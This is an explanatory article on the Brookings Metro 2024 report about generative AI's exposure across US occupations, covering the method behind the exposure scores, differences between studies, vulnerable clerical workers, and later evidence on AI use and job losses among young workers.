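# Brookings Metro's 2024 report "Generative AI, the American Worker, and the Future of Work"

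## What the report is and how it measured exposure to AI

*Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* is a report by Molly Kinder, Xavier de Souza Briggs, Mark Muro and Sifan Liu on how AI that produces text, code and images could change jobs in the United States. Brookings Metro, the part of the Brookings Institution that studies cities and regional economies, published it on October 10, 2024. Its best-known finding is that more than 30% of American workers are in occupations where generative AI could disrupt at least half of the tasks. About 85% are in occupations where it could affect at least a tenth of the tasks.

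The report began a multiyear Brookings project of research, storytelling about workers, and meetings between employers, unions, officials and others. For its proposals, Kinder and colleagues drew on a workshop they held with more than 30 experts in June 2024. They argue that the country is unprepared because lawmakers have produced few concrete measures on automation, unions are weak in most of the industries where AI could change the most work, and employers are hurrying to adopt the technology with few guidelines on how to treat their staff.

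The Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA paid for the analysis. The last three sell AI or the chips that run it. The data came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through its researcher Pamela Mishkin, who also gave advice at several stages. An AI company has some interest in both large estimates of what AI can do and small estimates of the harm, so it is hard to guess which way these ties would bias the report, if at all. Brookings states that its publications represent only their authors' views.

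In this research, a *task* is a unit of work that the US Labor Department lists for an occupation in its O\*NET database. *Exposure* is the extent to which a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. *Augmentation* means that AI helps a worker do a task, and *automation* means that AI does the task in the worker's place. Exposure covers both, so readers can't tell from a high score whether a worker will get a better tool or lose a job.

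### From tasks to a score

The ratings came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET. The researchers judged each task by whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker of average skill needs by at least half, with a result that a reviewer could not tell apart from unaided work. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but picked it because annotators could easily interpret it.

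Each task got one of three ratings:

- **E0**, not exposed. This covers any task that requires hands or walking, precise measurement, a lot of contact in person, or a final decision about someone's livelihood. Annotators in doubt were to choose E0.
- **E1**, exposed to a language model alone. Examples are translating a text, answering emails and summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2**, exposed only with added software. Examples are summarising long documents, finding current facts on the internet and searching an organisation's own files. Tasks that needed image tools had a label of their own at first, which the researchers then merged into E2.

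Human annotators and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, applied the test. The humans mostly rated 2,087 "detailed work activities", generic actions that several occupations can share, and also rated some of the tasks. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and combined all the labels into task ratings. GPT-4 rated every pairing of task and occupation directly, using slightly different instructions, which the researchers had adjusted until its answers agreed better with human ones.

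Three scores for each occupation follow from the ratings. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those ratings, then:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound that measures exposure to language models on their own. Zeta is an upper bound that assumes all the added software is built. Beta, the midrange score, gives E2 tasks half credit because the software they need takes further investment. Kinder and colleagues used beta.

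Take an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. Its alpha is 0.3, its beta is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and its zeta is 0.7. Two quite different occupations arrive at the same beta:

| Ratings of the ten tasks | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three E1, four E2, three E0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ten E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Five E1, five E0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

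In the second row, a chatbot alone could not halve the time any task takes, but the right software could halve it for every task. "Half of tasks disrupted" accurately describes only the third row and is a loose reading of beta in general.

An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. In some of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the three E0 tasks in the first row were supplemental, the occupation's beta would rise to 0.59, and if the three E1 tasks were supplemental instead, it would fall to 0.41. Such shifts largely cancel out across all occupations, and the researchers found that the weighting made no meaningful difference to their results, though it could for a single occupation near the threshold.

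In the last step, each worker gets the score of their occupation, and the headline figure is the share of all workers whose score is one half or more. This threshold is separate from the 50% in the time-saving test. If the ten tasks in the third row take equal time, halving the time spent on five of them saves a quarter of the working week, though a larger saving per task would raise that. At one point Kinder and colleagues conflate the two thresholds by describing the occupations that score one half or more as ones where AI could save 50% of the time on tasks.

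### Why the count is 19% in one study and over 30% in the other

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 19% of workers are in occupations where at least half the tasks are exposed to AI, while Kinder and colleagues, using data from the same source, estimated more than 30%.

The headline figure most likely differs from the 19% because it uses a different rater. The 19% is based on human annotations, which Eloundou and colleagues treat as their primary results, while the headline almost certainly uses GPT-4's ratings. Kinder and colleagues explicitly attribute only one pair of figures to GPT-4's ratings, the 36% of women and 25% of men in occupations above the threshold. But women and men hold fairly similar numbers of American jobs, so those two figures average about 30%, in line with the headline.

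GPT-4's ratings were slightly higher than the human ones, with an average beta across occupations of 0.34 against 0.30. Even a small rise in scores moves many occupations across the half-way line of 0.5, because many score close to it. Among the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues could match with older measures of automation, the top quarter scored at least 0.50 under GPT-4's ratings and at least 0.47 under human ones.

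A second clue is the number of occupations with a zeta of 1, meaning that they have no E0 tasks. GPT-4's ratings produced 86 of these and the human ratings produced 15. Every task in such an occupation contributes at least half a point to beta, so the occupation cannot score below 0.5. At least 86 occupations therefore score 0.5 or higher under GPT-4's ratings.

It also means ties could matter. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly 0.5, so it counts if the rule is "at least half" but not if the rule is "more than half". Kinder and colleagues write "at least". Eloundou and colleagues write "at least 50%" in their abstract but "over half" in their results. If the two teams treated ties differently, that explains some of the gap.

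According to the 2023 paper, GPT-4 tended to score the most exposed occupations lower than the humans did, which seems to suggest the opposite. But I would expect that of almost any second rater, because occupations chosen for one rater's high scores will include some that the rater scored too high.

 

All of this is inference, and a recount from the occupation scores would be needed to show how much each factor contributes.

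The headline figure also depends on how the researchers worded GPT-4's instructions. When Eloundou and colleagues ran a second, slightly different prompt, the 75th-percentile exposure score fell from 0.50 to 0.40. With those ratings, fewer than a quarter of the 750 occupations would have reached the 0.50 threshold, and the Brookings figure would probably have been well below 30%.

The choice of score matters more than the rater or the prompt. Under the human ratings, about 3% of workers are above the threshold on alpha, 19% on beta and 49% on zeta. The shorter version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024 gives a similar range, from 1.8% to just over 46%, but those are shares of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each.

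The Brookings report's 30% figure is based on beta, which counts what AI could do with software that might not yet have existed. Kinder and colleagues explain in the appendix that the score assumes a moderate amount of future innovation, yet near the top of the report they present the 30% as evidence of what "existing" generative AI can already do. Alpha comes closest to measuring the models of the time on their own, and on alpha the human ratings put only about one worker in thirty above the threshold.

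### The label "more likely to automate"

The exposure measure does not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, so Kinder and colleagues added OpenAI's estimates of how likely GPT-4 was to complete each task without human oversight. If a task had both high exposure and a high likelihood of unsupervised completion, they labeled it "more likely to automate". They then added up these tasks by occupation. The report does not give the cut-off for "high" on either measure, so readers cannot reproduce the labels from it.

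The estimates probably come from an exploratory exercise in the *Science* article. Autor and Thompson (2024) reproduced a page of that article in their lecture slides, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise*. GPT-4 sorted tasks into five levels by how much of each task a system built on a language model could complete alone, reliably and to a high standard. Its ratings were not checked against human ratings. It rated only 1.86% of tasks as fully automatable, but more than 71% as having at least some component that a model with added software could plausibly do well.

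The automation ratings explain 55.6% of the variation in the exposure ratings. Part of this overlap may come from how the measures were built. Kinder and colleagues list things GPT-4 can do "autonomously", such as answering questions about a document or making recommendations from written input. Most of these also appear, almost word for word, in the exposure rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, as examples of work that a model could speed up.

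Arnon used the five levels to produce another much larger estimate in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania. He found that AI could automate at least half the work in 42% of American jobs. The levels, as he lists them, are none of the task, up to 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, and all of it. He ignored tasks in the lowest two levels, counted those in the next two at their midpoints of 70% and 95%, and averaged over each occupation's tasks.

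More jobs pass Arnon's test of automation than pass the Brookings test of exposure, even though the Brookings test sounds easier. This is at least partly because of how tasks are scored. In beta, a task that needs added software counts for at most 0.5, however much of it AI could do, while Arnon counts a task at 0.7 once AI could do more than half of it.

Arnon also shows that interpreting the levels differently can change an estimate substantially. The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same ratings to estimate that tasks worth about 20% of GDP were exposed, while Arnon's estimate was 40%. Eloundou and colleagues had assigned the middle level a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of such a task, and excluded those tasks. Arnon included them, using the original definition that AI could do 50 to 90% of the task.

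### How much weight the ratings can bear

GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed 65.6% of the time on the three-way choice behind beta. Random labeling in the same proportions would have produced agreement on roughly 39% of tasks, so the ratings carry information. They are less reliable on what a language model can do alone. Agreement there was 80.8%, but chance alone would produce about 75%, because both raters gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between the two sets of alpha ratings was just 0.22. Eloundou and colleagues report closer agreement for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks can cancel out.

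The two raters could agree and both be wrong, and neither had done most of the jobs in question. The human annotators had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they were not occupationally diverse. The annotators usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Casino cashiers and online merchants, for instance, both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but cashiers handle money in person, while online merchants can do everything from a computer. A single rating for that activity will be misleading for one of them.

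The method also treats a job as the sum of its tasks, an assumption Kinder and colleagues challenge with the example of fashion models. The job's listed tasks include applying makeup, wearing costumes and posing, none of which a chatbot can do, so its exposure looks low. But a retailer can use AI to generate pictures of fictional models instead of hiring real ones. The method misses this threat because the AI performs none of the listed tasks.

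The same authors also name errors in the opposite direction, because an exposure score leaves out the legal risk, privacy concerns, cost and customer preferences that keep firms from using AI where it would technically work. It also omits changes in job quality and any new occupations that AI creates. They call the result "rough-draft speculation" and recommend it as a guide to which occupations might see more disruption than others. Eloundou and colleagues also prefer a relative reading, in which an occupation at 0.6 is simply much more exposed than one at 0.1. That advice suits the rankings much better than it suits a headline about the share of workers above a fixed threshold.

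Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* adds that many forecasts of this type do not distinguish full from partial automation, and that some rely on judgements of AI that later progress has made outdated. The second problem is fairly serious here, because the raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of context and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. Even with image tools, the model could not process video or read detailed measurements from a picture.

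By late 2026, ordinary chatbots can read documents many times that long, search the web and work from images, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Much of what the rubric lists under E2 no longer needs special software. If every E2 task became E1 and nothing else changed, beta would rise to equal zeta, and the share of workers above the threshold under the human ratings would rise from 19% to 49%. Some E0 tasks would presumably move as well, though manual tasks would mostly stay E0.

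## Which occupations, workers and places are most exposed

Differences between occupations are more informative than the finding that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for 85% of workers, because nearly every occupation includes something that a language model could speed up. If the 85% figure uses the midrange score, as the headline figure does, an occupation with ten tasks meets this low threshold when a chatbot alone could halve the time for one task, or when a chatbot with added software could halve the time for two.

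Most of the highly exposed fields pay well and require degrees. Kinder and colleagues list computing and other technical work, business and finance, architecture and engineering, and law. Office and administrative support also scores high, although it pays less and often requires no degree. Manual work scores lowest, and the effects on lower-paid service jobs will probably be fairly modest too.

Teaching, health care and social services fall in between. AI could save elementary school teachers and registered nurses substantial time on about a third of their tasks. For teachers, these include grading, planning activities and writing reports. Nurses would still have to examine patients and put in IV lines, but could save time keeping records, evaluating diagnostic tests and modifying treatment plans.

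### A reversal for professionals but not for clerks

Kinder and colleagues present this pattern as a break with the past. Earlier technologies mostly replaced routine work that follows explicit rules, such as manual bookkeeping or assembly, and tended to help managers, analysts and others whose work was harder to reduce to rules.

Brookings's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) had documented the older pattern. It used McKinsey Global Institute estimates of the share of each job's tasks that existing technology could take over, counting robots and ordinary software as well as AI. The share averaged 55% in occupations that don't require a bachelor's degree and 24% in those that do. The lowest-paid jobs were the most exposed.

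But office administration was already among the most vulnerable occupations in that study, along with production, transportation and food preparation. Generative AI therefore reverses the pattern for lawyers and engineers, but for clerks it continues a trend that Kinder and colleagues trace back decades.

*What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, by Muro, Whiton and Maxim, also found the reversal for professionals in November 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It used a measure built by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He extracted pairs of words such as "diagnose disease" from the titles of AI patents and checked how often similar pairs appeared in job descriptions. Workers with bachelor's degrees were the most exposed education group, and exposure peaked around the 90th percentile of pay.

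On that measure, however, men were more exposed than women, and office support scored below average. Many of the patents were for recognising images, detecting faults and controlling machines, which probably explains why farming and factory work scored high and clerical work did not.

| Study | What it measured | Higher-paid workers | Men and women | Office support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muro and colleagues, January 2019 | Share of tasks that automation of any kind could take over | Less exposed | Men 43%, women 40% | Among the most exposed |
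| Muro and colleagues, November 2019 | Overlap between job descriptions and AI patents, in standard deviations from the average | More exposed | Men 0.22, women −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Kinder and colleagues, October 2024 | Tasks for which a language model could halve the time | More exposed | 36% of women and 25% of men in occupations scoring at least half | Among the most exposed |

Better-paid workers are thus more exposed to AI on two quite different measures. The results for women differ between the measures, so the 2024 finding on sex applies to language models and shouldn't be extended to AI in general.

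### Why the report singles out clerical work

Women are more exposed to generative AI than men because they hold the large majority of the nearly 19 million office and administrative support jobs and a disproportionate share of white-collar jobs that require a degree.

Kinder and colleagues found five sectors with relatively high exposure and high automation potential, meaning AI could probably do many of their tasks without supervision. They single out office support because it also employs so many people. Jobs such as bookkeeper, bank teller and payroll clerk have long given women without degrees stable work, decent pay and some chance of promotion. Women who lose these jobs may have to take work that is less secure and pays less.

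The evidence on automation potential is weaker than the evidence on exposure because it relies on GPT-4's unchecked ratings, but a separate index from the International Labour Organization is consistent with it. In high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that women's employment has also grown more slowly than men's in the more exposed American occupations.

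Clerical work is also the main source of AI exposure for workers whose households have relatively low incomes. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes 2025) used a different exposure measure and counted 30.6 million highly exposed workers. One in five lived in a household with less than 80% of the local median income, compared with 28% of all workers, so lower-income workers were underrepresented among the highly exposed. But half of the highly exposed lower-income workers had office and administrative support jobs, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers.

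The 2024 report contains no exposure figures by race or disability, and Kinder and colleagues ask for more research on both. They do note that white workers hold a disproportionate share of some of the most exposed jobs, while the racial makeup of bank tellers and HR assistants roughly matches that of the workforce.

The 2019 studies can't fill that gap because their results by race conflict. In the January study, 47% of Hispanic workers' tasks and 44% of Black workers' tasks were automatable, compared with 40% for white workers and 39% for Asian workers. In the November study, Asian and white workers were the most exposed. Occupation-level scores also can't show whether employers would treat people in the same job differently.

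### Which exposed workers could find other work

Exposure alone does not show what would happen to people who lost their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure with *adaptive capacity*, a measure of how well workers in an occupation could move to other work. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also worked on the paper.

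The full method is in a paper by Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*. They scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the workforce, on four things:

- **Savings.** This is the median worker's wealth after subtracting unsecured debt and any equity in a home, business or vehicle.
- **Transferable skills.** An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those of many other jobs, with extra weight for occupations that are large or that the government expects to grow.
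- **Local job density.** This is the number of jobs per square mile, on a logarithmic scale, in the areas where people in the occupation work.
- **Age.** A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score, because older people tend to have more trouble finding new work.

Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations. A score of 75 means that an occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers. They measured exposure with the same midrange formula as the 2024 report.

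Researchers found 37.1 million workers in the top quarter of exposure. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. For example, payroll clerks and financial analysts both have an exposure score of 50%, but payroll clerks score 15 on adaptive capacity and financial analysts score 99.

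This separates professionals from clerks, whom an exposure ranking puts side by side, and makes the difference between the sexes much larger than in the 2024 report. Women were about 1.4 times as likely as men to be above that report's exposure threshold, but they make up 86% of the 6.1 million, or roughly 5.2 million women to 0.9 million men. The result also strengthens the case for focusing on clerical workers, because it draws on their savings, age and skills and doesn't rely on GPT-4's guesses about automation.

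The 37.1 million workers are a different group from the 30% in the 2024 headline. In the 2026 study, the top quarter starts at an exposure score of 46%, so at most about a quarter of workers can be in occupations that score 50% or more. Manning and Aguirre may have used the human ratings, which were lower than GPT-4's, and merging occupations into broader groups could also have lowered some high scores.

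#### Why another version gives 3.3 million

The summary of a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre, which has the same title as their paper, gives 3.3 million vulnerable workers, compared with 6.1 million in the paper. The chapter covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce. Of the 34.7 million workers in the top quarter of exposure, 23.9 million are above the median for adaptive capacity.

The summary most likely describes an earlier draft. The paper had a different title in September 2025, when Papanikolaou (2025) commented on it in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*. The smaller sample can't be the whole explanation, because the number of highly exposed workers outside the vulnerable group fell slightly between the two versions, from 31.4 million to 31.0 million, even though the sample grew, so some occupations must have changed category.

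Ten occupations account for all 6.1 million workers, and three of them (general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries) account for 5 million. The cut-off for adaptive capacity is a score of 25. The 2.5 million general office clerks score 22 and the 831,000 medical secretaries score 23, so a small revision to the index could move both groups above it and reduce the total to about 2.8 million. Receptionists, who score 30, are already excluded.

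The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity across occupations is more robust than the count. It is 0.50, and *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.47 using public data instead of the proprietary employment figures.

#### What adaptive capacity leaves out

Manning and Aguirre don't predict who will lose a job. Their scores are also averages for whole occupations, so a young network architect in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old who has spent an entire career in that job at a small firm elsewhere.

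A high score doesn't guarantee that a displaced worker will recover easily either. Of the four components, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), far more than transferable skills do (0.23), so much of the apparent resilience of exposed professionals comes from their savings. Savings let people search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre found only limited evidence that this leads to better-paid jobs. They also cite research in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, although other studies found that education reduces losses.

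Papanikolaou notes that in his research with colleagues on earlier technologies, some workers lost earnings even when a technology increased demand for their occupation, because newcomers had the skills employers now wanted. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers. He also questions the decision to exclude housing, which is many households' main form of saving. He would prefer to weight the components by evidence of how much each helps.

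The index works least well when AI affects many related jobs at once. It relies mostly on evidence from localised layoffs, after which people could move to similar work nearby. Its skills component scores an occupation higher for resembling other jobs, even if those jobs are just as exposed to AI. A software developer whose skills would suit a dozen other kinds of computer work looks very adaptable on the index, but would be much less adaptable if demand for all of them fell together.

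### Big cities, college towns and state capitals

Local results come from a February 2025 follow-up, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ*, which combined the OpenAI exposure scores with local employment data. The October 2024 report has none. Exposure was 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. It was 35% across all metropolitan areas and 30% in the rest of the country. California counties ranged from 42.8% in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7% in Mono.

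It is less clear what the city percentages measure. The article describes them as the share of workers who could see AI change half or more of their tasks. But according to its method note, the researchers multiplied each occupation's exposure score by the number of local workers in it and added up the results. Dividing that total by all local jobs gives an average exposure score, which is different from the share of workers above a threshold.

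Suppose two towns each have only two occupations, with half the workers in each:

| | First occupation's score | Second occupation's score | Average score | Workers in occupations scoring at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 60% | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Town B | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0% |

The towns have identical averages, yet half the workers in Town A are above the threshold and nobody in Town B is.

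The method note is probably right that the local figures are average exposure scores. Since most Americans work in metropolitan areas, the local figures imply a national figure of about 34%, which matches GPT-4's average score across occupations. The share of workers above the threshold is closer to 30%, judging by the figures for women and men. If so, the average job in San Jose has an exposure score of 43%, and the share of San Jose workers above the threshold could be higher or lower.

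The places most exposed to generative AI are very different from those most exposed to older forms of automation. In the January 2019 study, the average worker in Toledo, Ohio, could lose 50% of tasks to automation, compared with 40% in San Jose. In 2025 San Jose was among the most exposed cities and Toledo among the least. The patent-based study had already ranked San Jose first among the 100 largest metropolitan areas and Las Vegas 98th, but it also placed factory centres such as Detroit and Grand Rapids near the top.

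Brookings concluded that information workers in big cities would gain the most from generative AI and also suffer its most difficult job losses. The 2026 research casts doubt on the prediction about job losses. Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in each of 927 areas in occupations with both high exposure and low adaptive capacity. San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%) were below the national average of 3.9%. The highest shares were in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerical staff. In January 2019, Muro and colleagues had described similar places, including Ithaca and Bismarck, as "relatively well-insulated" from automation.

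The two maps are compatible, because a city can have many exposed workers and relatively few vulnerable ones. The vulnerable share also varies little on the second map, from 2.4% to 6.9%, with 90% of areas between 3.1% and 5.2%. Big cities still have the largest number of vulnerable workers, because 2.9% of a million workers is 29,000 people, while 6.9% of 20,000 is fewer than 1,400.

The map also probably understates the disadvantage of small towns. Manning and Aguirre gave each occupation a single national score for adaptive capacity, so a secretary in Laramie gets the same score as a secretary in San Jose, even though the San Jose secretary has far more employers within driving distance.

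## Whether exposure has led to AI use and job losses

The rankings of occupations, workers and places are all based on what AI could do. Kinder and colleagues warn that a high score does not predict job loss. Exposure leads to job losses only if people use AI for the work and employers need fewer workers as a result. By late 2026 researchers had data on both.

### How well exposure predicts use

The most detailed evidence on use comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. The true figure is probably higher, because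 people may not notice AI features inside other software.

The researchers compared these answers with several exposure scores. Beta, the score in the 2024 Brookings report, accounts for 40% of the variation in use between occupations, zeta for 50%, and alpha for less than 5%. Taking into account software that didn't exist yet was reasonable, at least for predicting where people would use AI two or three years later.

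Exposure predicts much less well which individuals use AI. Occupation explains less than 18% of the differences between workers in AI use, and the exposure measure zeta explains about 8%. People who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it, and no task had more than 70% of workers using AI. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the task and the worker together explain 44%. Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn to use AI for one part of their job and then try it on others.

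### Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict

Bick and colleagues used the exposure measure zeta to predict the share of workers in each occupation who would use AI, then compared the predictions with the survey. Many of the jobs that Kinder and colleagues worry about most are among those with the largest gaps between exposure and use.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
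|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Some of these figures could be flukes, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included and the table shows extreme cases. The result for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. The clerical pattern is more credible because it appears in several similar jobs.

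Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may have fewer technical skills and less incentive to experiment, and may work with more confidential data and fixed procedures. Many of the jobs with unexpectedly high use give workers a lot of autonomy. The survey did not test these explanations.

Low AI use among clerks doesn't necessarily mean their jobs are safe, because they can lose work to AI without using it themselves. A clinic that installs an automated phone line needs fewer receptionists even if none of them has used a chatbot. The survey also can't measure AI use by people who have already lost their clerical jobs. Still, clerical work could be safer than it looks if the privacy rules and procedures that limit clerks' use of AI also stop employers from automating the work.

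Something similar can happen when a manager takes over part of an assistant's work. In *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University says that AI now takes her meeting notes, which frees her to take part in the discussion. Her boss could presumably use the same software to take the notes without her.

The low figures are stronger evidence against the hope that AI will help clerks do their jobs than against the warning that it will replace them. AI can help clerks only if they use it, and most clerks in these occupations don't.

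### Why Claude data show a weaker link

Kinder had already compared exposure with use in an October 2025 study for the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. She and her co-authors found little correlation between a job's exposure and the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in that job. According to Brookings' article about the study, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, coding dominated the Claude conversations, and writing was also overrepresented. The article attributes the gap between exposure and use to obstacles such as privacy, liability and poor access to data.

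Part of the gap probably comes from the chat records. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it relies heavily on generic categories. It filed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's conversation about revising a contract could easily be filed under that task.

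Each company's customers also differ from the workforce as a whole, so the moderate correlation in the survey is a better estimate of how closely AI use follows exposure than the near-zero correlation in the Claude data.

The Claude data are more useful for showing how businesses use AI. About half of chatbot use was augmentation, but when companies connected Claude to their own software, 77% of tasks were automation. Surveys of individual workers could easily miss that kind of use.

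### Total employment has been stable

The Budget Lab study mainly looked for job losses in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) lists Martha Gimbel and Molly Kinder among the study's authors and gives its release date as October 1, 2025.

The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure hardly changed, although the share in the most exposed jobs should have fallen if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs also did not rise. The overall mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT.

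Brookings concedes that the method could miss small, early disruption, though it would detect large-scale disruption. Grouping occupations by exposure can also hide losses. Clerks and financial analysts are both highly exposed, so if employers cut 100,000 clerks and hired 100,000 analysts, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs would stay the same.

The historical comparison is also only mildly reassuring. Computers took decades to change the workplace, so one would expect little disruption in the first 33 months even from a technology that later eliminated many jobs.

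The result was much the same a year later, when the Budget Lab's update of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Young workers have fallen behind

Payroll records show a decline that the Budget Lab's method could have missed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision puts it at 19%.

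The three Stanford researchers used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. The 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's beta scores, the type Kinder and colleagues used, and tracked employment in each group by age.

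Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 16% is a regression estimate that removes changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% only compares growth rates. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in just under a year.

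This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations. Base pay changed little, though the data exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Total employment can be stable while employment among exposed young workers falls, because they are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Exposed young workers were therefore less than about 6% of the sample, so an 11% fall in their employment removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in it. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6% over the same period, and even in the most exposed fifth of jobs it grew by 4%.

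Reduced hiring is also harder to detect in national unemployment figures than layoffs are, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper that also appeared as EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline was caused by the sharp rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Others have suggested remote work, a correction after technology firms hired too many people in the pandemic, and the pandemic's damage to education.

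Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusting for other differences between them. This table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Employment change relative to the least exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
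| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. This is fairly good evidence that rates don't explain the gap, but the interest-rate measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs. The pattern also largely holds when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

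The role of remote work is less settled. A study by Lambert and Schindler, which used job adverts and online professional profiles, found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss the study but could not reproduce its result with payroll data.

Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically significant. The researchers reply that AI may affect jobs through education, since AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. But they can't tell from the data whether this or some other shock to graduates explains the result, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation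 in the least exposed fifth.

The exposed jobs had also followed a different trend from the least exposed jobs before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points early in the pandemic and have lost about 30 since mid-2020. A return to normal could explain 13 points of that loss, but not the other 17.

The way people use AI provides more direct evidence that it reduced employment. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mainly delegated tasks, with no similar fall where they mainly used Claude as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But this test depends on sorting chats into occupational tasks, which Bick and colleagues consider unreliable.

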